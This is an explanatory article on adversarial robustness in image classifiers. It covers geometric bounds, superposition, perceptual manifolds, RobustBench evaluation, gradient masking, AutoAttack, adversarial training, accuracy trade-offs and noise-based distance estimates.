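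A ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but a gradient search still found errors. The researchers kept the search on the sphere where it started, so every point it visited was a valid input with a known label. The nearest error was on average 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

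Let a be a classifier's accuracy on the inner sphere (at least 0.5) and d the number of dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues prove that the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(a)}{\sqrt d},$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The proof assumes that inputs spread uniformly over a sphere and assumes nothing about the classifier. At 99% accuracy Φ⁻¹ is 2.33, which gives a distance of 0.10 in 500 dimensions. To double it, the classifier would have to cut its error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

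Small changes suffice on a high-dimensional sphere because nearly all its area lies close to the equator, whichever direction one takes as the pole. In 500 dimensions, any one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere is typically within 0.045 (1/√500) of zero. Errors are farthest from the other points when they form a cap around one pole, but a cap that holds 1% of the area must extend down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, only slightly higher than most of the points.

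The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and in all of them the nearest errors were about as far away as the bound permits. On this dataset, then, moving errors further away requires making fewer of them. Errors are not inevitable, although high dimension makes any that remain close. A network with a quadratic activation function learned the two spheres perfectly when it had unlimited training data, and *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that classifies the spheres almost perfectly even under attack.

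Photographs do not fill a sphere, and the first check on real images contradicted the simple version of the argument. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of MNIST images and lies at an average distance of 6.59. An ordinary network they trained had an error rate of 0.7%, but its nearest errors were only 1.3 away. The shape of the data would allow a similar error rate with errors five times as far away, so the network or its training must account for the difference.

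Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, look at the size of the network. For n training examples in d dimensions and a network with p parameters, they prove that the Lipschitz constant L must be at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}.$$

The theorem assumes that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost the same value at almost all inputs. High-dimensional spheres and bell curves have this property. The theorem also assumes that the network fits the training labels more closely than their random noise would justify, so it has to memorise some of the noise. The network's output must change smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters must not be extremely large.

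The proof is roughly a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a smooth function is rarely far from its average, so the chance that one fixed function matches n noisy labels is about e^(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a family with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

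CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so nd is about 154 million. With constants omitted, the formula gives a minimum Lipschitz constant of 10 for a network with 1.54 million parameters and 1 for a network with 154 million. The absolute values depend on input scaling and noise, but the ratio suggests that a network large enough to fit the labels may still be far too small to fit them smoothly.

This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption of isoperimetry. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that a general-purpose probability bound does not account for how smooth a function is, whereas isoperimetry gives a much tighter bound for smooth functions in high dimensions. Without that assumption, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) obtains only a lower bound of √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension. For the network with 1.54 million parameters, the minimum falls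 from 10 to 0.18, which rules out very little. The theorem also does not guarantee that training a large network will find a smooth function.

### Features that share directions

Researchers who study the inside of networks use "feature" in a narrower sense than Ilyas and colleagues do, for a property that a network represents as a direction among the activations of a layer. Superposition is the storage of more features than the layer has dimensions. The directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also partly activates others. If feature i has activation aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1, the layer's reading for feature j is

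$$a_j+\sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j\cdot v_i).$$

The sum, called interference, stays small on ordinary inputs as long as few features are active at once, and the network can learn a threshold that suppresses what remains.

An adversary can make the interference between stored features add up. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, with directions spread as evenly as possible. The squared overlaps between one feature and the other 99 then sum to 4. A perturbation of length b that changes only the other 99 features, each in proportion to its overlap with the target, moves the target's reading by 2b. Changing the target itself by b would move its reading by only b, and a random perturbation of length b to the other 99 would typically move it by 0.2b. This is the linear argument about many small changes, applied to stored features instead of pixels. It explains why the perturbation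 would look like noise, because theperturbation consists of many features unrelated to the target.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 inputs into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When inputs are usually zero, a network can store many of them with little interference because few are active at once, so the researchers could control superposition by changing the share of zeros. Across 30 networks, vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, apart from a dip where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. To test the reverse, they trained the networks on adversarial examples. The resulting robust networks stored fewer features per dimension, and in the pair compared in detail, the robust network had half as much average interference.

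Intervening in both directions gives better evidence of cause than a correlation does, but changing the share of zeros also changes the data on which Gorton and Lewis measured vulnerability. For ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could neither set the amount of superposition nor measure it directly. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features, and found that these rebuilt the activations of robust networks more accurately. They read this as less superposition and had no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks respond to less of what is in an image, and simpler activations would be easier to rebuild however the features are arranged.

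*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) describes a task with a known right answer for every input. Each input holds amounts of evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence in total. A network passes the input through m hidden units. Attacks succeeded when there were fewer hidden units than classes, but when the numbers were equal, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples at any perturbation budget. This suggests that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, at least in this setting.

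They also predicted the best perturbation from the network's weights, and gradient attacks found almost the same one (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match). In a linear network, the gradient of a score difference is the predicted direction, so a gradient attack could hardly find another, which makes this agreement less impressive than it looks.

Networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently when the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. The transfer rate was 98% when correlations in the data forced every network into nearly the same arrangement.

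Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the ten class scores of a CIFAR-10 vision transformer. They used the final layer's weights to predict how an attack from one class to another would shift the remaining eight scores, then correlated the predictions with the actual shifts.

| Width of the narrow layer | Accuracy on ordinary images | Correlation between predicted and actual shifts |
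|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.16 |

Interference in the final layer explains attacks well when a network must fit ten classes into two dimensions. It explains little at width 10, where attacks still succeeded. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier computes ten scores from hundreds of dimensions, so it looks more like the width-10 network unless training leaves most of those dimensions unused. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can do this. In networks without a narrow layer, it reduced the effective number of dimensions from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. Their CIFAR-10 measurements don't cover any superposition deeper in the network.

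Gorton and Lewis did not explain why robust training should reduce superposition. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, proposes that the network drops its non-robust features and so has fewer to store. Elimadi tested this in the same kind of small network, multiplying 30 of the 100 inputs by 6 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them fragile. Robust training dropped exactly those 70 at all four settings tested, whereas ordinary training dropped none at the two settings with the most zeros.

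The match is perfect, but the set-up makes it easy to achieve. An attack can be as large as a tenth of the average length of the input, which is about 1 or slightly more with these data. The fragile inputs never exceed 0.2, so the attack can be several times larger than any of them, and a network trained against it gains little by using them. A better test would use two groups that are less clearly separated, or real images.

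### How much of image space a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at all the inputs that a network accepts instead of the neighbourhoods of test images. They define the network's perceptual manifold for a class c as

$$\{x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\},$$

the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. For CIFAR-10, D is 3,072. To draw a sample from this set, they start from an image of random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence passes 90%.

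They estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ along the samples' principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}.$$

If ten directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 10. If one of the ten has a hundred times the variance of each of the others, the ratio is only about 1.2. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become almost equal in high dimensions. The second neighbour is typically 3.5% farther away than the first in 20 dimensions, but only 0.14% farther in 500 dimensions.

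| CIFAR-10 inputs | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Inputs that a standard network accepts as that class | about 3,060 | at least 500 |

The standard network in this comparison correctly classifies 94.78% of ordinary test images but none under attack. Most of its samples look like noise to a person. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, behaves similarly at higher resolution. CLIP's region for a string of random letters has about as many dimensions as its region for "a photo of a bedroom".

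Salvatore and colleagues argue that such a region fills so much of image space that every image lies close to it. They make the argument precise for an ellipsoid with d dimensions and a randomly placed centre. The expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac d6}-R_{\text{eff}}\right\}^2,$$

where R_eff is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Each coordinate of the point and of the centre has a variance of 1/12, so their difference has a variance of 1/6. In the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing can reduce that difference, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the ellipsoid covers the distance up to its own radius and leaves the excess, which gives the second term.

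The first term is 509 when d = 20, almost as much as the expected squared distance between two random points (512), and is zero when d = 3,072. In a simulation with large ellipsoids, the squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension grew.

The formula does not quite show that dimension is what matters. A full-dimensional ellipsoid with a radius of only 1 would have an expected squared distance of 468, so a small region can be far away whatever its dimension. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas an L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. The ellipsoids show the direction of the effect, but the region is still too far away for an ordinary attack to reach.

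The main evidence therefore comes from 18 networks listed on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional regions. The most robust ones had a participation ratio of about 250, far above the 10 of real photographs. As the dimension fell, the squared distance from random noise to the region grew from nearly zero to about 600. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter, but the ordering of the networks was similar. In the most robust networks, a few classes had ratios between 80 and 140, and the samples for those classes began to look like horses, dogs and deer.

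### Does the correlation show a cause?

Nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional regions, so the correlation between low dimension and robustness was not guaranteed. But robust training could produce both separately. It pushes the boundary away from the training images, and it may also lower the dimension of the regions, even if the lower dimension isn't what protects the network. Testing whether lower dimension itself protects a network would require an intervention, such as training a network with a penalty on the dimension of its regions and then attacking it. The comparison of the 18 networks did not include such an intervention.

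The sampling method may also explain part of the link between dimension and distance. Because confidence varies continuously, a network that is 95% confident about an image is more than 90% confident about all sufficiently similar ones, so the accepted region has 3,072 dimensions in every one of these networks. The two estimates instead measure how the samples spread, which depends on where they start. If noise needs only a slight change to be accepted as a cat, the resulting samples are still almost pure noise, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072. If a network requires larger changes, its samples end up further from noise and the ratio is probably lower.

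Another problem is that the 90% threshold selects inputs on which robust networks are unusually confident but standard networks are no more confident than usual. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about test images that they classify correctly, while standard networks often exceed 95%. Halving a network's scores before it converts them into probabilities would shrink the accepted region without changing any label or the network's robust accuracy. Repeating the comparison with thresholds matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the correlation remains.

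### Which explanations fit together

The non-robust features and superposition explanations are easy to combine, since the first concerns what a network learns and the second concerns how the network stores what it learns. Gorton and Lewis can account for the relabelling experiment by arguing that a perturbation carries interfering combinations of useful features, so a second network can learn from it. The two views differ over where fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues treat it as a property of the pattern in the data, while Stevinson and colleagues think the same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the others and fragile in one that does not.

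The network without superposition resisted every attack, but its data contained no useful but fragile patterns for it to learn. The example with two measurements has no superposition, and its most accurate classifier is still fragile. Superposition and useful but fragile patterns are probably each enough to make a classifier fragile.

On the spheres, a network becomes more robust only by making fewer errors, whereas a network whose accuracy comes partly from non-robust features may have to make more errors to become robust. The results on real images favour the second view, or at least count against the first. The standard CIFAR-10 network above is very accurate but has no robust accuracy, and Gilmer and colleagues note that adversarial training had already increased robustness without reducing test error.

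The geometric argument also needs data that vary in many directions. If CIFAR-10 photographs of one class have only about 20 dimensions, the sphere bound only weakly constrains errors among realistic images. In experiments with fewer than 100 dimensions, Gilmer and colleagues trained networks in which the attack found no errors. Salvatore and colleagues avoid this difficulty by attributing the high dimension to the set of inputs the network accepts, most of which are not realistic images.

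Gao and colleagues blame fragility on networks that use too few features, while Elimadi finds that robust training makes a network use fewer. The two findings concern different features, so they need not conflict. Elimadi's robust network drops weak signals, whereas the network that Gao and colleagues study relies on a weak signal and ignores strong ones. Both results are consistent with the advice that a classifier should rely on the directions in which the classes differ by the largest absolute amount, even if other directions separate them more reliably on ordinary data.

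Each explanation suggests measuring something different. If non-robust features are the cause, a metric should record how much of a network's accuracy remains when an adversary may alter its features. Robust accuracy does this for a chosen perturbation budget. Testing whether the perturbations transfer would also help, because an attack that works on only one set of weights needs a different fix from one that works on many networks.

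The sphere argument implies that researchers should report the error rate and the average distance to the nearest error together. A network whose distance is already close to the geometric limit can improve only by making fewer errors, whereas the MNIST network had room to improve at the same error rate. For Bubeck and Sellke, the relevant measure is how the network's Lipschitz constant compares with the minimum for a network of that size, though this minimum is hard to state for real images.

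For superposition, the metric would be the overlap between feature directions. It can be computed directly from the final layer's weights, but earlier layers require sparse autoencoders or another indirect method. For the last account, the metrics would also include the extent of the accepted region and its distance from unrelated inputs. Tests limited to the neighbourhoods of ordinary images would miss the failures that these measurements would reveal.

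## Robustness leaderboards for image classifiers: accuracy under a fixed budget of change

Researchers rank image classifiers mainly by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For N test images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$,

$$RA(\varepsilon)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\ \text{ for every } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon\big],$$

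where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. At ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy. An image adds to the score only if its minimal perturbation distance is greater than ε, so a list of those distances fixes the score at every budget. (An image that the network already gets wrong has a distance of 0.)

Suppose two networks have these L∞ distances on ten images, in brightness steps of 1/255:

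- Network A: 2, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 9, 10, 11
- Network B: 0, 0, 1, 3, 9, 10, 12, 14, 15, 18

| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 80% |
| 4/255 | 90% | 60% |
| 8/255 | 30% | 60% |
| 12/255 | 0% | 30% |

Network A leads by 30 points at a budget of 4/255 and trails by 30 at 8/255. A leaderboard with a single budget shows only one of these results.

For large networks nobody can compute the distances exactly, so testers attack each image and count how many the network still gets right. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but an image that survives may still be misclassified under some other allowed change. Images that withstand every allowed change survive any attack, so the measured accuracy is never lower than the true robust accuracy, but it can be much higher. At 8/255, for example, seven of network A's images have a failure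 within the budget. If an attack found only three of them, A's measured accuracy would be 70%, and A would appear to beat B.

In an example from RobustBench's installation guide, switching from a standard gradient attack to a stronger one lowers a network's measured accuracy on 50 CIFAR-10 images from 58% to 54%. A few networks also have a proof that gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. RobustBench lists a small five-layer network with 32.64% accuracy under attack and 32.24% by proof, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point, but it classifies only 44.73% of ordinary images correctly. The more accurate networks on the list have no such proof, so their scores are only upper bounds.

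### Gradient masking

Most attacks follow the gradient, so they can fail when a network's gradient is zero, random or misleading. If the toy network with score gap 20(x − 0.77) first rounds the brightness x to the nearest hundredth, the gap becomes a step function whose slope is zero almost everywhere. At x = 0.8, the gradient no longer shows an attacker which way to change x, but the answer still switches near 0.77.

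In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They broke seven, one of them only partly (Talluri, 2026, *AUTO-ART*). To attack defences that used rounding or similar steps, they ran the network unchanged but treated the step as a smooth function when computing the gradient. For defences that randomly resized or cropped the image, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

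Four published defences on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list have a robust accuracy below 2%. A fifth defence keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes the output jump as the input changes. It scored 18.50% under the standard test, and 7.40% when two of the test's attacks, one of which uses no gradients, were restarted more times. An attack designed for this defence reduced the robust accuracy of a different network of the same type to 0.16%.

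The CLEVER score, which Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, was meant to avoid dependence on attacks. It estimates the Lipschitz constant near an image and divides the margin by it. To make the estimate, a tester

1. draws many batches of random points within a radius R of the image,
2. computes the length of the gradient of the score difference at each point,
3. keeps the largest value from each batch, and
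4. fits an extreme-value distribution to those maxima.

According to extreme-value theory, if gradient lengths have a finite upper limit, the maxima of large samples cluster below it in a predictable shape. Fitting a curve to these maxima gives an estimate of the limit, even though no sampled point reached it. This estimate serves as the Lipschitz constant, and the score is the resulting distance or R, whichever is smaller.

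Goodfellow objected that gradient masking inflates the CLEVER score just as it inflates attack results. On the staircase, every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated constant is also zero and the score takes its maximum value, R, although a failure lies 0.03 away. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) also cites such successful attacks as evidence that CLEVER is inadequate in some conditions.

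CLEVER's theory does not strictly apply to a staircase function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant. This is a weak defence of the score, because the theory does apply to a smooth network with very narrow, steep stretches between flat ones, and random sampling would still be likely to miss the steep stretches.

### Adversarial training

The defence that has held up best is adversarial training, which changes the training data instead of hiding the gradient. At each step, as *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes it, the method generates adversarial examples against the current network and trains on those in place of the clean images. In symbols, training looks for the weights θ that solve

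$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is the worst perturbation for the network as it stands, and the outer minimum adjusts the weights to withstand it. Madry and colleagues made this version standard in 2018. They approximated the inner maximum by projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps of the fast gradient sign kind,

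$$x_{t+1}=\Pi\big(x_t+\alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_x J(\theta,x_t,y)\big).$$

Here α is the step size, and Π moves any pixel value outside the budget back to its edge. One large step relies on the gradient at the original image, which Sotoudeh and Thakur found to be a poor approximation of the gradients further along. PGD computes a new gradient after each small step. This slows training, because with ten steps each training update needs about eleven gradient calculations instead of one.

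### AutoAttack and the rules of the leaderboard

For years each new defence came with its own choice of attack, and the settings of that attack affected the score. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack (2020) replaced them with four fixed attacks, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss** is PGD with an automatic step size. It raises the usual training loss without aiming at any particular wrong class.
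- **Targeted Auto-PGD** aims at one wrong class at a time and uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that reaches a given wrong class, using a linear approximation of the boundary much as DeepFool does.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random square patches and keeps a change if it makes the network's answer worse.

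An image counts as robust only if all four fail. The second attack addresses a simple form of gradient masking. If a designer multiplies all of a network's scores by 100, no label changes, but a lead of 3 becomes a lead of 300. The gradient of the usual loss is then proportional to roughly e⁻³⁰⁰, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The targeted attack instead maximises

$$-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{(1)}-\tfrac12\,(z_{(3)}+z_{(4)})},$$

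where $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, $z_t$ the score of the target class and $z_{(k)}$ the k-th largest score. Multiplying every score by 100 leaves this ratio unchanged.

Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended networks. According to Talluri, they found lower robust accuracy than earlier evaluations had for all but one, often by more than 10 points.

Designers can overfit a defence to a fixed test, so RobustBench restricts which defences it accepts. According to its documentation, a network must in general have non-zero gradients, and it must use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the network much more robust. One example is diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it. Talluri reports that its apparent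 robustness collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness enough times.

RobustBench also invites adaptive attacks, which target one particular defence, and lists the AutoAttack score alongside the lowest score anyone has obtained. One entry, which adds a differential-equation block to an existing network, scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but 64.20% under perturbations built against the network without the block. AutoAttack can also fall short on less exotic networks. Talluri cites a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks.

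### The best scores so far

On CIFAR-10, the usual budget is an L∞ size of 8/255. Progress on this benchmark has come largely from more training data, much of it images made by generative models.

| Year | Training data | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 only (Madry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled images | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra data, larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
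| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The last row comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024), which measured how robust accuracy grew with network size, the amount of data and the quality of the synthetic images. Its curves levelled off near 90%, so scaling alone would not reach a perfect score. In a small experiment, people looked at the attacked images that had fooled the best network, and the study estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some perturbations had changed the picture enough that the original label no longer fitted. The network was therefore probably not clearly wrong on some of the 26% of images counted as errors, and 100% is probably not a sensible target at this budget.

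Two years later, as of 2 April 2026, RobustBench still ranked the 2024 network first. It ranked above MeanSparse, an addition to the same network that removes small deviations of its internal features from their averages. MeanSparse scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. But removing small deviations also flattens the gradient, and an attack that replaced this step with a smooth one reduced the score to 73.10%. The addition had apparently made the network slightly less robust than before, or at least no more robust. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, RobustBench lists a drop from 44.78% to 42.25% for the same method, which lost first place there too.

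In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces the final layer of an adversarially trained network with one that measures the distance to a typical example of each class. These typical examples depend on the network's provisional answers, so a tiny change in the input can change them abruptly. Wang acknowledges that this obscures gradients and that standard attacks would give a false sense of security, and so attacks the defence through several substitute networks instead. Given what happened to MeanSparse, the reported gains may not survive attacks by other researchers.

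For ImageNet, the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed RobustBench in July 2026 and found a highest AutoAttack score of 62.12%, with 78.80% ordinary accuracy. That entry also uses MeanSparse, with the large vision transformer Swin-L, so a stronger attack may lower its score. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports 62.3% for an adversarially trained Swin-L without MeanSparse. That figure comes from only 1,000 images and is uncertain by about 1.5 points either way, so the difference between the two scores means little.

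### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

To measure how much ordinary accuracy a network loses through robust training, we have to compare it with a network that had ordinary training. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 networks on RobustBench. The table shows the average difference in percentage points, first from the best ordinary classifier on record and then from an ordinary network of the same or a similar design.

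| Images and budget | Networks | Against the best ordinary classifier | Against a similar design |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The second comparison better measures how much adversarial training lowers accuracy, because the first also includes the difference between old and new designs. It is still rough, because for about half the networks no published accuracy existed for an ordinary network of the same design, and Bunzel used a related one instead.

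The measured loss in ordinary accuracy depends on the reference network, even when the design is identical. A robust WideResNet-28-10, a widely used design, has an ordinary accuracy of 92.44% on CIFAR-10. That is 3.6 points below the figure Bunzel uses for the design and 2.3 points below the ordinarily trained copy on RobustBench. Both losses are much smaller than the average of 7.6 points, which includes many older networks.

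Ordinary and robust accuracy have also risen together over the years, as the CIFAR-10 scores above show. A trade-off between them is still possible, because better data and larger networks could raise both even if, at each stage, making a network more robust lowered its ordinary accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the loss can be unavoidable. In a version of their example, one strong feature agrees with the label in 95% of images, and thousands of weak features are each very slightly correlated with it. An attacker can shift every weak feature just enough that together they look exactly as they would for the other class. An attacked image of class +1 then usually looks like an ordinary image of class −1 whose strong feature disagrees with its label.

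Such misleading images make up 5% of ordinary data. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy gets at most one in five of them wrong. It therefore gets at most one in five of the matching attacked images right, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature scores 95% with or without the attack. The argument applies to any classifier, so no training method can avoid this trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy.

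Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that real photographs do not overlap in this way. Suppose that any two images from different classes are more than 2r apart, and that a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest image. An image moved by less than r is still closer to its original than to any image of another class, so its label can't change. The classifier is therefore both perfectly accurate and robust up to r. The team found that the separations in CIFAR-10 and other collections were well above twice the usual budgets. They concluded that the losses come from training methods, which produce networks that are not smooth enough or do not generalise well enough.

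Both arguments are valid, but they assume that photographs resemble different kinds of data. Measurements of real images support Yang and colleagues, but their result shows only that a good classifier exists. The classifier in their proof needs the labels of the test images, and there is no guarantee that a network can learn an equivalent from training data. The separations were also measured on a finite sample. CIFAR-10 lacks many valid pictures that fall between a typical cat and a typical dog, so the true gap between the classes may be narrower. The human experiment of Bartoldson and colleagues also suggests a narrower gap, since a perturbation of 8/255 sometimes changed what people saw. Bunzel's averages cannot settle the disagreement, because they measure the losses of current methods rather than those of the best possible method.

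### One score for many budgets

Bunzel deliberately keeps ordinary and robust accuracy apart, on the ground that any single number hides the trade-off. McCoppin and colleagues combine them across all budgets, but count only performance that is good enough to use. They choose a minimum acceptable accuracy τ and define expected viable performance as

$$EVP(\tau)=\int_0^{D_\tau} a(\delta)\,d\delta,$$

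where a(δ) is the accuracy at budget δ and $D_\tau$ is the budget at which accuracy first falls below τ. This is the area under the accuracy curve up to the point where the classifier stops being useful. It corresponds to an average over budgets, each equally likely, with accuracy below τ counted as zero.

For the two networks tested on ten images, a threshold of 50% gives an area of 5.9 brightness steps for network A and 6.3 for network B. With a threshold of 65%, A's area is 5.4 and B's is only 2.2, because B's accuracy falls to 60% at a budget of three steps. Without a threshold, the area equals the average minimal perturbation distance, which is 6.8 for A and 8.2 for B. This metric differs from an average like DeepFool's because it uses a threshold, and the choice of threshold can change which network ranks higher.

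McCoppin and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with an accuracy threshold of 70%. The network trained against perturbations with an L2 length of 0.5 had a larger area than those trained against longer ones. Training against longer perturbations lowered accuracy at small budgets and raised it mostly where it was already below 70%. They suggest default thresholds of 25% for ten classes and 1.7% for a thousand, which are far too low for most practical purposes. The metric requires an attack at every budget, which takes much longer than a single test, and each of those accuracies is still only an upper bound.

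### What a high score establishes

A robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 means that the network still classified that share of the test images correctly when AutoAttack could change each colour value by up to 8/255. The score is a poor guide to accuracy under other kinds of change. Talluri cites MultiRobustBench, which tested 16 networks against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found that worst-case accuracy was below random guessing. How alarming this is depends on how severe the strongest attacks were, but networks that score well for one norm can evidently do very badly under other kinds of change.

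A high score does not show that a network divides images into classes as people do, either. Reznik and colleagues took four adversarially trained ImageNet networks and used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures to which two of the networks assigned different labels with high confidence, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people chose between the same two labels. An individual's answer matched the majority choice of the other participants about 86% of the time. Each network matched people's answers between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to separate it from another network.

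Those last figures are less bad than they look, because the average over the four networks had to be 50%. When two networks always disagree, each human answer matches only one of them. The figures do show that no network matched people clearly better than the rest. If one network's boundaries had been the same as people's, it would have matched their answers about 86% of the time, and the others would have matched well below half.

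It is fairer to test networks on pictures that were made to cause disagreement between other networks. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 additional robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 pictures. On average, these networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The pictures were chosen to be difficult for networks of this kind, so the gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs.

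These results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores, because adversarial training constrains a network only on images within 4/255 of its training photographs, and the generated pictures did not have to be near any photograph. Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people noticeably more often, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest link.

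## Image classifiers under random noise: certified radius and probability of failure

Random noise does far less damage than a change of the same size chosen to cause an error, as Szegedy and colleagues found with handwritten digits. Testing with random noise alone can therefore make a network look stable even when almost every image has a failure close to it. But the error rate under noise still gives some information about how close the nearest failure is, and for one kind of classifier it can be used to prove that no failure lies within a certain distance.

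### Estimating the distance to a boundary from noise

Gaussian noise of scale σ adds an independent random number to each pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. With n values, the whole perturbation has a typical L2 length of σ√n. Now suppose that the decision boundary near an image is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it. That part is a single number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If a share μ of the noisy copies ends up on the wrong side, the boundary must lie at a distance of

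$$d=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu).$$

For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so the boundary is 2.33σ away. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this calculation to argue that adversarial examples should not be surprising. The table shows the result for σ = 0.1 and the same error rate.

| Input | Number of values | Typical length of the noise | Distance to the boundary |
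|---|---|---|---|
| Three measurements | 3 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 3,072 | 5.54 | 0.23 |
| Photograph of 224 by 224 pixels | 150,528 | 38.8 | 0.23 |

In the last row, a typical noise vector is 388σ long, 167 times the distance to the boundary, yet the classifier still labels 99% of the noisy copies correctly. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the boundary, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

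The formula assumes a flat boundary, which real networks don't have, so Ford and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the flat-boundary prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

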